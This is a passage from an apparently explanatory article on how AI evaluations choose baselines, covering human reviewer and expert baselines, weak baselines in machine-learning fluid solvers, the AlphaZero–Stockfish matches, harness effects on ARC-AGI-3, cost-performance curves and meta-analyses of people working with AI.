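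Journals also usually consult two or three reviewers rather than relying on a single average one. If three reviewers each had an independent 27% chance of finding each error, together they would find about 61% of them. The true figure would probably be lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors. Individual reviewers can vary widely. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an experiment with nine planted errors in which reviewers found three on average, and nearly a quarter found one or none.

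So even a generous adjustment for several reviewers leaves a large gap between 61% and 96%. Adjusting for the instructions is harder, because nobody knows how many errors the same people would have found if asked to look for all of them. The models also raised false alarms in 14% to 29% of cases where nobody had inserted an error. An editor would need the same figure for human reviewers to know whether they or the models were more useful.

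King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, avoided the problem with instructions. They used 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics feedback before they submit to a journal. The service chooses reviewers carefully, pays them well and tells them to be comprehensive. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

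King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same papers in two setups. In one it had the reviewers' own guidelines and no extra tools, and in the other it had a specially written prompt and web search. The AI's reviews beat the human reviews on every criterion and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Earlier comparisons with ordinary journal reviews gave mixed results. In one, human reviewers for *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did.

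The weakness in King and Worthington's design is how it measured quality. Another AI model, GPT-5.5, did most of the judging, and former journal editors judged a sample. King and Worthington did not test whether the reviews led to better papers. Rust's team had a list of known errors but compared the models with reviewers who were not trying to find them all. A stronger test would give well-paid reviewers papers with planted errors and ask them to list every error. Even without such a test, the two results support each other, because the low human score in one study and the human defeat in the other can't have the same explanation.

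### Who writes and marks the test

A human baseline can also be too high. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), human experts solved 92.4% of 413 business problems, while the best AI model, Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9%. The problems include a German personnel decision that requires consulting a works council. The 47 professionals who wrote the problems drew on cases from their own careers, and for each problem they wrote a checklist of 5 to 10 things that a good answer should contain.

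But the experts were answering their own questions and had already decided what belonged on the checklist, which the models couldn't see. They also answered only 33 of the questions, while the 56.9% is for all 413. Before a question could enter the benchmark, its author had to rewrite it until a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average. Choosing questions that an AI model does badly on lowers the scores of similar models without making the questions harder for their authors.

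Knowing the checklist seems to have mattered a lot. Experts met 94.9% of the checklist items and Fable 5 met 61.9%, but their general quality ratings were much closer, at 4.33 and 4.14 on a scale from 1 to 5. The evaluators, who didn't know which answers were human, preferred the expert's answer to every model's in 74% of rankings. So the experts probably had a real advantage, but a much smaller one than 92.4% against 56.9% suggests. Arnal and colleagues could measure this advantage better by having experts answer each other's questions without seeing the checklists.

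A scoring scheme can favour AI instead. In another part of the *Science* study, AI scored 89% on patient management decisions and physicians scored 34%. In the critique, allenlimd points out that one question offered 19 points for listing suitable tests and deducted none for unnecessary ones. A model that lists everything will therefore outscore a doctor who orders only the tests she needs. The physicians' scores also came from an earlier publication, with different graders. The emergency experiment was better in this respect, because the physicians and the AI assessed the same patients and the graders didn't know whose answers they were marking.

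Hiding the source of an answer works less well when the grader can guess it from the style. AI models may prefer text written by other AI models, so King and Worthington tested whether their result held after they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. They also chose a judge from a different developer, a sensible precaution because *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that automated graders can recognise models from their own family and mark them more favourably.

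Rust's team took a greater risk here. The judges were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, according to Gomenyuk (2026), a Russian news report whose title translates as *Large language models detected methodological errors in clinical studies better than people*. The winning model was also a Claude. But the judges had to follow a fixed answer key and did not know which model had written each review, which leaves less room for favouritism than simply asking them which review was better.

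### Giving people and AI the same resources

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, dealt with many of these problems in one design. They tested how well AI models choose machine learning experiments and interpret the results. To separate this from programming skill, they had a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, carry out every experiment. The model or person being tested decided what to try next, and the coding agent wasn't told which was giving it instructions.

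The 24 human experts had research experience related to their tasks, and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to read the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. Experts and models had the same limits of 40 hours of computing on one high-end processor and 120 hours in total. At least two experts tried each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt on each became the baseline. Each model's result was an average over six runs per task.

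The main measure is a compute multiplier, calculated at a score that both sides reached:

multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. When Jaffe and Sherburn scored everyone on the seven tasks that Claude Fable 5.1 didn't refuse, Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68, with an interval from 0.76 to 3.81, so it was not clearly ahead of the experts.

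Comparing the best human attempt with an average AI run favours the humans, which makes the result for Opus 5.5 more convincing. But 24 experts across eight tasks is only about three people per task, and the best of three is on average only 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The confidence interval comes from resampling the tasks and the model's runs, so it doesn't directly measure how much the result would change with different experts.

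Opus 5.5 and the experts had equal computing time, but an average run cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The expert's budget would pay for 32 runs of the model, so a comparison at equal cost would probably favour the AI more. However, many researchers would normally use AI to design or interpret experiments, and Jaffe and Sherburn did not let the experts do so, which probably put them at a disadvantage.

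Unlike most research, the tasks also come with a reliable way to score progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had worked with the scoring method available and might also have done worse without it, so the drop doesn't show that the model had fallen behind people.

### What developers should report

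Readers can make these judgements only if they know how the developer tested people. STREAM sets out what a developer should report about a human baseline, with a minimum standard and a higher one for full credit.

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | How many took part and their qualifications, including field and experience for experts | How the developer recruited them, and any likely bias in the sample |
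| Scores | Suitable summary statistics, such as the mean | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and any important differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the developer motivated people, how long they spent on a typical question, and any problems during the test |

Several of the problems above would appear in the last column. Arnal and colleagues' experts answered a small subset of questions that they had written themselves, an important difference from the AI test. Having to explain the choice of statistic would make it harder to present the better of two people as "the best human".

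A developer with no human baseline should explain why. STREAM accepts that testing people may be illegal, unsafe or too costly, or that it may be uninformative because weaker models already do far better than experts. The developer should then offer another reference point, such as a threshold set by a panel of experts or, if its model is not among the most advanced, the score of a frontier model that did better.

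STREAM covers tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In a product announcement, a weak human baseline makes the system look more useful than it is, but in these safety tests it can make the system look more dangerous than it is, because the model appears to outperform experts who were not really trying. STREAM therefore recommends giving people enough time, suitable tools and good incentives when a test is meant to show what experts can do.

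The standard scores how well an experiment is reported, not how well it was done. A developer could test two unpaid people from the wrong specialty and still earn full credit by describing them accurately. Readers would have to notice that they were the wrong people.

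## Which earlier systems and simple methods belong in the comparison?

For many tasks, the best alternative to a new AI system is other software, such as a competitor's model, the conventional program that specialists already use, or a simple method that a competent programmer could set up in an afternoon. Evaluators can easily leave out the one that would have done best.

Researchers may use an outdated, badly tuned or under-resourced baseline, or they may miss a simple method altogether. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several fields where simple methods were missed. In one, none of the seven deep learning models (large neural networks trained on data) tested predicted how cells respond to genetic changes better than simple baselines did. In another, one-layer linear models beat far more elaborate networks at long-range forecasting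 on nine datasets.

### Machine learning for fluid equations

A well-documented case comes from physics. The equations of fluid flow describe, for example, how air moves around a wing. Conventional programs called solvers divide space into a grid and solve these equations approximately. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer, so researchers have tried to save time by training neural networks to produce similar answers.

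McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed this research up to April 2023. They found 76 papers whose authors claimed to beat a conventional solver. They judged that 60 of the papers (79%) used a weak baseline, 14 used a strong one, and 2 were doubtful. To be fair, a comparison had to follow two rules:

1. Compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time.
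2. Use a conventional method that is efficient for the equation in question.

The most cited paper in the review broke the equal-accuracy rule. In it, Li and colleagues reported that their new network, the Fourier neural operator, took 0.005 seconds on a problem that took a conventional solver 2.2 seconds, a ratio of 440, and they claimed speedups of up to 1,000 times. But the solver's answer was much more accurate than the network's. Someone who needed only the network's accuracy could have run the solver on a coarser grid and finished far sooner.

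McGreivy and Hakim repeated the comparison at equal accuracy. Their solver needs very few grid cells because it fits a curved surface inside each one instead of storing a single value. A 7-by-7 grid was enough, and the network's advantage fell to a factor of 7. The network ran on a graphics processor and the solver on a laptop's ordinary processor, so the hardware may account for some of the remaining advantage.

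A paper can follow the equal-accuracy rule and still compare against an inefficient method. Kochkov and colleagues reported a speedup of 40 to 80 times at equal accuracy, but their baseline was a type of solver that is slow for their problem. McGreivy and Hakim found that a more suitable type ran over 80 times faster than that baseline on a graphics processor, making it slightly faster than the machine learning solver. Kochkov's team later tried a stronger baseline too and reached a similar conclusion.

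McGreivy and Hakim reran ten papers' comparisons with stronger baselines. The machine learning solver lost in seven, and its advantage shrank in the other three. They mostly picked highly cited papers on simple problems, so the same proportion may not hold for other papers. The 79% figure also depends on two people's judgement. They gave papers the benefit of the doubt and emailed the authors to ask about errors. In six of the 15 replies, the authors disagreed, and McGreivy and Hakim changed several entries as a result.

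Neither rule covers the cost of building the network. McGreivy and Hakim recommend also reporting N, the number of problems someone would have to solve before the network repaid that cost. Their formula can be rearranged as:

N = (time to generate data + time to train) / (solver's time per problem − network's time per problem)

Suppose that generating the data and training the network take 10 hours, or 36,000 seconds. The network saves 2.195 seconds per problem compared with a solver that takes 2.2 seconds, so it makes up the 10 hours after about 16,400 problems. It saves only 0.03 seconds compared with an equally accurate solver that takes 0.035 seconds, seven times as long as the network. It would then take 1.2 million problems to make up the 10 hours, and few users have that many to solve.

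### Why weak baselines persist

A lack of expertise is part of the explanation. Even specialists find it hard to predict which solver will be fastest for a given equation, and McGreivy and Hakim think machine learning researchers often don't realise how much the choice matters.

But researchers also benefit from weak baselines, because conferences and journals favour positive results and a weaker baseline makes a result look better. Three papers in the review reported a comparison with a weak baseline in the abstract and a comparison with a stronger one later in the paper. Papers with fair comparisons also tended to claim smaller improvements, so an enormous speedup is a good reason to check the baseline first.

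Researchers are much less likely to mention speed in an abstract when the comparison goes against them, so reading only abstracts gives too favorable a picture. McGreivy and Hakim looked at 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which specialists know to be slower than conventional solvers on this kind of problem. Only 5 of those papers (8%) mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 papers (80%) that claimed an advantage.

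Citations can make the problem worse. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) warn in *REFORMS*, a reporting checklist for machine-learning-based science, of a feedback loop in which findings that fail to replicate attract more citations than findings that hold up. A later researcher may then copy the baseline from a well-cited paper, a choice that is easy to defend to reviewers even if the baseline was weak.

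### Baselines built by AI

Peer reviewers could insist on a better baseline, but they rarely have time to build one themselves. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, received 19,525 submissions in 2026, up from 11,603 the year before. Ellington and colleagues therefore tested whether an AI model could build one instead.

Ellington and colleagues took 36 prediction tasks from papers published between January 2024 and September 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. Each paper presented a deep learning method, for example to predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein. For each task, they gave Claude Opus 5 the training data and had it write one program to make the predictions. The program could run for up to 30 minutes on four ordinary processors, with no internet access and no pretrained models. Claude made five separate attempts at each task.

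The main measure is simple baseline strength:

strength = (baseline's score − trivial score) / (published model's score − trivial score)

The trivial score comes from a rule that needs no real modelling, such as always predicting the average. A baseline no better than that rule has a strength of 0%, and one that matches the published model has a strength of 100%.

Suppose a trivial rule gets 50% of cases right, the published model gets 90% and the new baseline gets 86%. The new baseline's strength is (86 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 36 / 40, or 90%. The formula also works for measures of error, where lower is better, because the top and bottom of the fraction both change sign.

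The result depends on the trivial rule. If a slightly better rule scored 80%, the same baseline's strength would be 6 / 10, or 60%. A strength of 90% also doesn't mean that the published model is only 10% more useful, because the last 4 points may come from the hardest cases and the ones scientists care about most.

Across the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. A few bad results pulled the mean down, including six tasks with a strength below 50%. All six required the program to work from raw sequences, molecular structures or the positions of atoms. But the baselines did well on several other tasks with the same kinds of data, so these six results don't show that such data needs specialised deep learning.

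On 12 tasks, the baseline matched or beat the published model. Those 12 models may still be useful. If a model and a baseline were equally good, the baseline would come out ahead about half the time by chance. For 13 of the 36 tasks, Ellington and colleagues also had to compare a baseline tested on one split of the data with a single published figure for several splits. A model may also be worth publishing for what it reveals about biology or chemistry. But anyone deciding whether to adopt one of these models should know that a program running for at most half an hour on ordinary processors predicts about as well.

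The baselines weren't always simple, either. Of the 157 programs that worked, 85 used gradient-boosted trees, a standard technique that combines many small decision trees, and 47 used PyTorch, a toolkit for building neural networks. They all took little compute to run, which matters more than simplicity for the strongest practical baseline. A researcher in 2024, before Claude Opus 5 was available, could still have built gradient-boosted trees herself if she had taken the time.

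There are several reasons to treat the headline figures with care:

- Of the 180 attempts, 23 crashed before producing predictions, and Ellington and colleagues left them out. Counting them as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but leaves the median at 95.5%.
- The AI could read documentation that stated the published score for at least 23 of the 36 tasks. It could not see the test answers, and an audit found no program that used the published score. With only one run per attempt, it also had no chance to keep adjusting the program until it reached the target.
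- The model may have come across the papers or their data during its own training.
- The sample includes only studies with public data. Researchers who share their data may be more careful than average about baselines, or may work on easier problems, so it isn't obvious which way this biases the result.
- Ellington and colleagues compared each baseline with the score in the original paper and did not rerun the published models under the same limits.

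The documentation may have helped in another way. In a smaller experiment, Ellington and colleagues withheld it but supplied the text of the paper. Results hardly changed on three of the four tasks that appeared in both experiments. On the fourth, which involved predicting finger forces from nerve and muscle signals, the baseline's strength fell from 101% to 15%. The documentation had included an instruction to use a separate model for each person and direction of movement, which the AI didn't get from the other material. So at least one very strong baseline seems to have depended on expert advice.

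### AlphaZero and Stockfish

Critics sometimes persuade researchers to repeat a comparison with a stronger baseline, as happened with the chess program AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described how DeepMind gave AlphaZero only the rules and trained it by having it play against itself. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the other 72.

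In *AlphaZero Chess*, Doggers collected reactions from top players and from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors. Romstad thought the result meant little because of the match conditions. Stockfish normally spends extra time on positions that need it, but each program had exactly one minute per move. The version of Stockfish was a year old and ran more parallel searches than anyone had properly tested, with too little memory for them. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero had a supercomputer while Stockfish had something like his laptop.

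A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reported new matches that answered most of these objections.

| | 2017 match | 2018 main match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads, 1 GB of memory for stored positions | 44 processor cores, as in the computer chess championship |
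| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's share of the points | 64% | 57% |

AlphaZero's opponent in both matches was the version of Stockfish that had won the 2016 championship. Silver and colleagues also ran matches against the newest development version and against one with a strong library of opening moves, and AlphaZero won those too.

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% of games to 84%. AlphaZero's lead also fell, from 100 to 52 points on the Elo scale, which measures differences in chess strength. I calculated these leads from the match scores, using the rule that a player who wins a share p of the match points is ahead by about 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) Elo points. The better conditions for Stockfish may not explain all of the fall, because longer thinking time could produce more draws between any two strong programs.

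The hardware objection is harder to settle because Silver and colleagues ran each program on the hardware it was designed for, and AlphaZero's specialised chips can't be equated exactly with ordinary processors. But AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, so its hardware would have had to give it more than a tenfold speed advantage to explain the main result.

So the claim that AlphaZero was the stronger player held up, though by a smaller margin, and so did the broader scientific claim. Silver and colleagues used the same method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong. The claim that it had overtaken Stockfish after four hours of learning is true but, as Romstad pointed out, misleading, because 5,000 specialised chips were generating games for it to learn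 from during those hours.

The strongest practical option for ordinary chess players hardly changed, because they could not buy AlphaZero's hardware. Conventional programs also kept improving. *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal* describes a later final of the same computer championship, in which Stockfish beat AllieStein, a neural-network program, with 14 wins, 5 losses and 81 draws.

### One model, two harnesses

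Similar disputes now arise about the harness around a language model. In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, an AI system has to explore unfamiliar games and work out their rules and goals without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in two ways. The scores and costs below come from the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

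| Harness | What the model keeps between steps | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with long histories condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely shared comparison put Astra at 99.9% and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 7.8%. The comparison mixed scores from different harnesses, a mistake TNW admitted making in its own launch coverage. On the standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%, so its lead is 55 points instead of 92.

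It would also be fair to give both models the better harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when the company let Sol keep its reasoning and condensed long histories. If Sol's 7.8% also tripled, it would reach about 23%, which would put Astra 77 points ahead. This rough estimate suggests that TNW's headline goes too far. With similar help, the older model would probably still be far behind.

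The harness matters a great deal, though. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. On the games it solved in both, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and were 3.66 times faster.

Which harness to use depends on the question. A researcher comparing the models themselves should use the same harness for each, although it may suit one model better than another. A customer will use the model and harness together, so she should compare the best version of each system she can get. That includes last year's model with its best harness, which may be enough for her needs.

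### Plotting score against cost

Even in the same harness, a system's score depends on how much someone spends on it. FrontierMath Erdős, described earlier, contains 68 open mathematics problems that Adamczewski and Bloom chose from 652 for their interest and difficulty. On a fixed budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved 2 of them, at about $10,000 per solution including the money spent on failures. Raising its total to 5 took over $200,000 more, or about $67,000 for each extra solution. That figure overstates the price of a new solution, because some of the extra money went on repeating problems Astra had already solved, but the actual price is still likely to be far more than $10,000.

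Astra's scores of 2 and 5 should be read together. Four other models solved none of the problems on the fixed budget, and comparing that zero with Astra's 5 would be unfair. Epoch AI (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved since it published the set, counting all solutions, with or without AI, so the fixed-budget result shouldn't be read as a limit on what was possible.

A graph of score against cost avoids having to pick one number. McGreivy and Hakim recommend such graphs for fluid solvers, and the same approach works for AI systems in general. Each system gets a curve, and the gain at a budget c is:

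gain(c) = new system's score at c − best score of any alternative at c

The table below uses invented figures for a new system and two alternatives.

| Budget per task | Simple method | Last year's system | New system | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 66% | 60% | 50% | −16 |
| $10 | 66% | 71% | 74% | +3 |
| $100 | 66% | 75% | 86% | +11 |

A developer could run the new system at $100 per task, compare it with last year's system at $1, and announce a lead of 26 points. But at equal budgets, the new system never leads the best alternative in this table by more than 11 points. A user with only $1 per task should use the simple method rather than either AI system, because it is the best option at that price, although it doesn't improve with more money.

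Baselines can also improve with more time. On nine tasks, Ellington and colleagues found that the mean strength of their automatic baselines was 88% after a single program of up to 30 minutes and 96% when the AI had five hours to revise its work. The difference was not statistically significant, and the AI could see the published scores only in the longer runs, so the benefit of the extra time is uncertain. But a researcher who tunes a new model for weeks and the baseline for half an hour can't rule out that the baseline would have matched the model with more tuning.

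Sometimes a graph shows no trade-off between cost and performance. Astra's run in the Provider Adapter cost less and performed better than its run in the standard harness, so a customer who can use the adapter has no reason to choose the standard harness.

The horizontal axis should measure whatever is scarce for the user. Silver and colleagues plotted playing strength against thinking time, which makes sense for chess because the clock limits both players. A laboratory that runs millions of fluid simulations should also count the computation used for training, divided among all the simulations it expects to run. If it expects to run only a few thousand, a conventional solver may use less computation in total, even though the network is faster on each one.

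## Should the comparison be with people who already use AI?

If the people who would use a new system already work with AI, as in the contract example, the comparison should start from what they achieve now. But their current workflow may not be the best alternative, since the AI might do better without the people, or the people without the AI. An evaluator therefore needs to answer three questions:

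- Does the new system alone beat the current workflow?
- Does the workflow improve when people use the new system in it?
- Does the new workflow beat the new system alone?

The answers can differ. The table below covers the invented contract firm, whose experts already use last year's system, and the experiment on fake hotel reviews, where people started without AI. It also includes an invented case in which the firm's experts are bad at judging when to trust the new system.

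| Case | Current workflow | New system alone | People with new system | New system alone beats current workflow? | Upgrade helps? | People still add something? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 86% | 84% | 87% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Contracts, poor judgement of new system | 86% | 84% | 85% | No | No | Yes |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Yes | Yes | No |

If only accuracy matters, the contract firm should upgrade in the first case and keep last year's system in the second, and a hotel website should let the AI sort its reviews unaided.

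An upgrade can make a workflow worse. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, cite research by Bansal and colleagues in which making an AI as accurate as possible on its own could reduce the team's performance. People found it hard to predict when a very complex model would be wrong.

Kulveit and colleagues want AI researchers to put much more effort into testing people and AI together, partly because they think contests between AI and people encourage developers to build replacements for workers. They would keep tests of AI alone as a cheap first screen and reserve tests with real participants mainly for systems close to deployment. That seems a sensible use of money, but the score of a person and AI working together can also mislead if nobody tests the AI alone, as the hotel reviews show.

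### The average result across experiments

The October 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues is the largest collection of evidence on these questions. It covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, where an effect size is one measured difference between two conditions. The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, speed and quality, so the review converts every difference to a common scale called Hedges' g:

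g = correction × (average with AI − average of the comparison) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary within the groups. The correction, a factor slightly below 1, removes a bias in small experiments. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means people with AI scored about 5 points higher.

The next table compares the results with those of the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

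| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

Both reviews found augmentation on average and no synergy. The synergy result looks worse in 2026, but the confidence intervals overlap a lot, so this isn't good evidence that people have become worse at working with AI.

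The 171 effect sizes come from 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 review. The other experiments never tested the AI alone, so readers can't tell whether the people contributed anything. It would also be a mistake to combine 0.53 and −0.35, because they describe different sets of experiments, and researchers who test AI alone may choose tasks on which they expect it to do well.

The −0.35 is probably also a little too low, because taking the better of two measured scores favours whichever was lucky, as with the best of several experts. If people and AI were truly equal and an experiment had 50 independent scores for each, the better mean would be too high by about 0.08 standard deviations on average, which is too small to explain the result. Removing eight outlying experiments has a larger effect, moving the figure to −0.20, but that is still clearly below zero.

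### When people and AI work well together

These averages are a poor guide to any particular workflow, because in both reviews over 90% of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance.

In the 2024 review, human-AI systems outperformed both the people and the AI alone when the people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, so people who were worse at the task could overrule a better AI.

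Augmentation follows the opposite pattern. Both reviews found that AI improved people's performance more when the AI was better at the task than they were. AI therefore tends to help people most on tasks where their input is least necessary, so a large improvement over people alone may be a reason to check how well the AI does by itself.

The type of task mattered too. In 2024, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose from a fixed set of options (effect size −0.27). They did better when people created something, such as a text or an image (0.19), although this figure came from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance.

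The 2026 review found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is plausible, because each can do what it does best, but the evidence is weak. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. Results for these factors can also change between reviews. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in the 2024 review but were associated with greater augmentation in the 2026 review.

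AI agents did almost all the work for the 2026 review. They started from 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts, and included 420 after looking for the full papers. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves checked 30 papers at each stage. They also had a model from a different developer check random samples of 30, and its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose figures it checked.

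Finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in up to about 10% of all the papers. The checking model could also have misread an experiment in the same way as the models it was checking. The review covers only peer-reviewed papers in English, so the newest AI systems are probably underrepresented. Smaller experiments also reported larger benefits from AI, which may mean that small experiments with disappointing results went unpublished. Still, the 2024 review reached similar conclusions using conventional methods and almost entirely different studies, so errors in the automation probably didn't produce the overall pattern.

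### The two-baseline test

A firm deciding whether to keep its own workflow needs more than an average. In September 2026, Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, proposed keeping a workflow only if it beats both the human alone and the AI agent alone:

E[T − H] > δ_H and E[T − A] > δ_A

T is the workflow's result on a task, H is what the human alone would have achieved, and A is what the agent alone would have achieved. E is the average over tasks. The two δ values are the smallest improvements worth having. If they are set to zero, any improvement is enough, but a firm could set them higher to cover the workflow's extra cost.

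Khosravi and Huo applied this test to two medical studies in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI. The data cover six settings and 8,723 judgements. Clinicians and AI gave the probability p that a patient had the condition, and each judgement scored 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the patient had it and 0 otherwise. A clinician who gives an 80% chance of melanoma scores 0.96 if the patient has it and 0.36 if not.

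The last column below is calculated from the other two and gives the share of the gap between clinicians and AI that clinicians closed by using the AI. The design numbers are labels from the X-ray study.

| Setting | Gain over clinician alone | Gain over AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, design 2, no patient history | +0.006 | −0.018 | 24% |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, with history | +0.002 | −0.014 | 14% |
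| Chest X-ray, design 3, no patient history | +0.019 | −0.025 | 43% |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with history | +0.011 | −0.016 | 40% |
| Melanoma, AI support | +0.084 | −0.021 | 80% |
| Melanoma, AI with explanations | +0.071 | −0.033 | 68% |

None of the six workflows passed. In every setting, clinicians did better with AI than without it but worse than the AI alone. Someone who saw only the first column for melanoma would probably call the workflow a success.

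Both chest X-ray gains with patient history could easily be due to chance. The shortfall of 0.021 for melanoma is 1.9 times its standard error, so the data are just about compatible with assisted clinicians doing as well as the AI. The assisted workflow still fails the test, which requires good evidence of an improvement.

The scoring may also favour the AI. Clinicians don't normally attach exact probabilities to a diagnosis, and someone who is good at recognising melanoma will lose points for stating 99% when 85% would be more accurate. Scoring the decision itself, such as whether to take a biopsy, might give a smaller gap. Some clinicians saw the same case more than once, so an earlier look may have affected a later judgement.

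Khosravi and Huo contrast these results with CentaurEval, a coding benchmark designed for collaboration. The agent alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, people alone solved 18.89%, and people with the agent solved 31.11%. People with the agent beat both baselines on average, but the published totals don't allow the same task-by-task analysis. The agent alone is a very easy baseline to beat because it hardly ever succeeds. The gain of about 12 percentage points over people alone is more informative.

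Passing the test doesn't make an upgrade worthwhile. The contract firm's new workflow would pass, but it is only 1 point better than the workflow the firm already had. A firm that already uses AI should add its current workflow as a third baseline.

### Which missing baseline to measure

Once a firm adopts a workflow, it sees only the workflow's results. To learn what the human or the agent would have done alone, it has to repeat some tasks, and an engineer's time is expensive. Khosravi and Huo worked out how to spend a limited budget on these repeats.

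The firm first runs a small pilot in which the workflow, the human alone and the agent alone all do every task. It uses the pilot to predict the missing results on later tasks. It then repeats each later task under a given baseline with probability

q = √(λs / (ηd²c))

subject to a minimum above zero and a maximum of 1. Here s is the expected squared error in predicting the missing result, c is the cost of the repeat, and d is the distance between the estimated gain and the gain the firm requires. The weight λ shifts money towards the baseline that needs more evidence, and η keeps total spending within the budget.

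The firm therefore repeats a task more often when the missing result is hard to predict, the comparison is close, or the repeat is cheap. If an engineer's repeat costs 25 times as much as the agent's and everything else is equal, the firm should be five times as likely to have the agent repeat a task as to have an engineer repeat one.

The firm also has to correct for having repeated only some tasks. For each task, it estimates the gain as

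T − m − (R/q)(Y − m)

where m is the predicted baseline result, Y is the actual one, and R is 1 if the firm repeated the task and 0 if not. Suppose the workflow scores 0.9 on a type of task, the firm predicts that a human alone would score 0.7, and the true human score is 0.8. If it repeats one task in five, the estimate is 0.2 for the four tasks it doesn't repeat and 0.2 − 5 × 0.1 = −0.3 for the one it does. The average over the five is 0.1, which is the true gain even though the prediction was wrong.

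Finally, the firm calculates a lower confidence limit for the gain over each baseline and keeps the workflow only if both limits exceed the required gains. In simulations where one comparison was much harder to settle, this method correctly identified a good workflow 77% of the time, compared with 65% for a standard method that ignores how close each comparison is. When the two comparisons were equally hard, the new method did worse, with 39% compared with 44%. When the workflow did not actually beat both baselines, the new method produced a false positive less than 4% of the time.

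However, the method can't make a small budget sufficient. Khosravi and Huo also tested it on chest X-ray data that they had shifted so that the workflow barely beat the AI. With a fifth of the budget that repeating everything would require, the method's typical error was about 0.010, as large as the workflow's gain over the AI, compared with 0.016 for the standard method. That budget also doesn't include the pilot.

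### Data scientists and judges

In some fields, AI alone has done worse than the best teams of people with access to AI tools. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2025 competition in which 29 teams had ten days to solve 17 prediction problems from six industries, such as forecasting demand or detecting insurance fraud. The teams could use any AI tools. Luo and colleagues later gave the same problems to three coding agents running Claude Opus 4.7, with no human help. The agents would have finished 9th, 10th and 11th.

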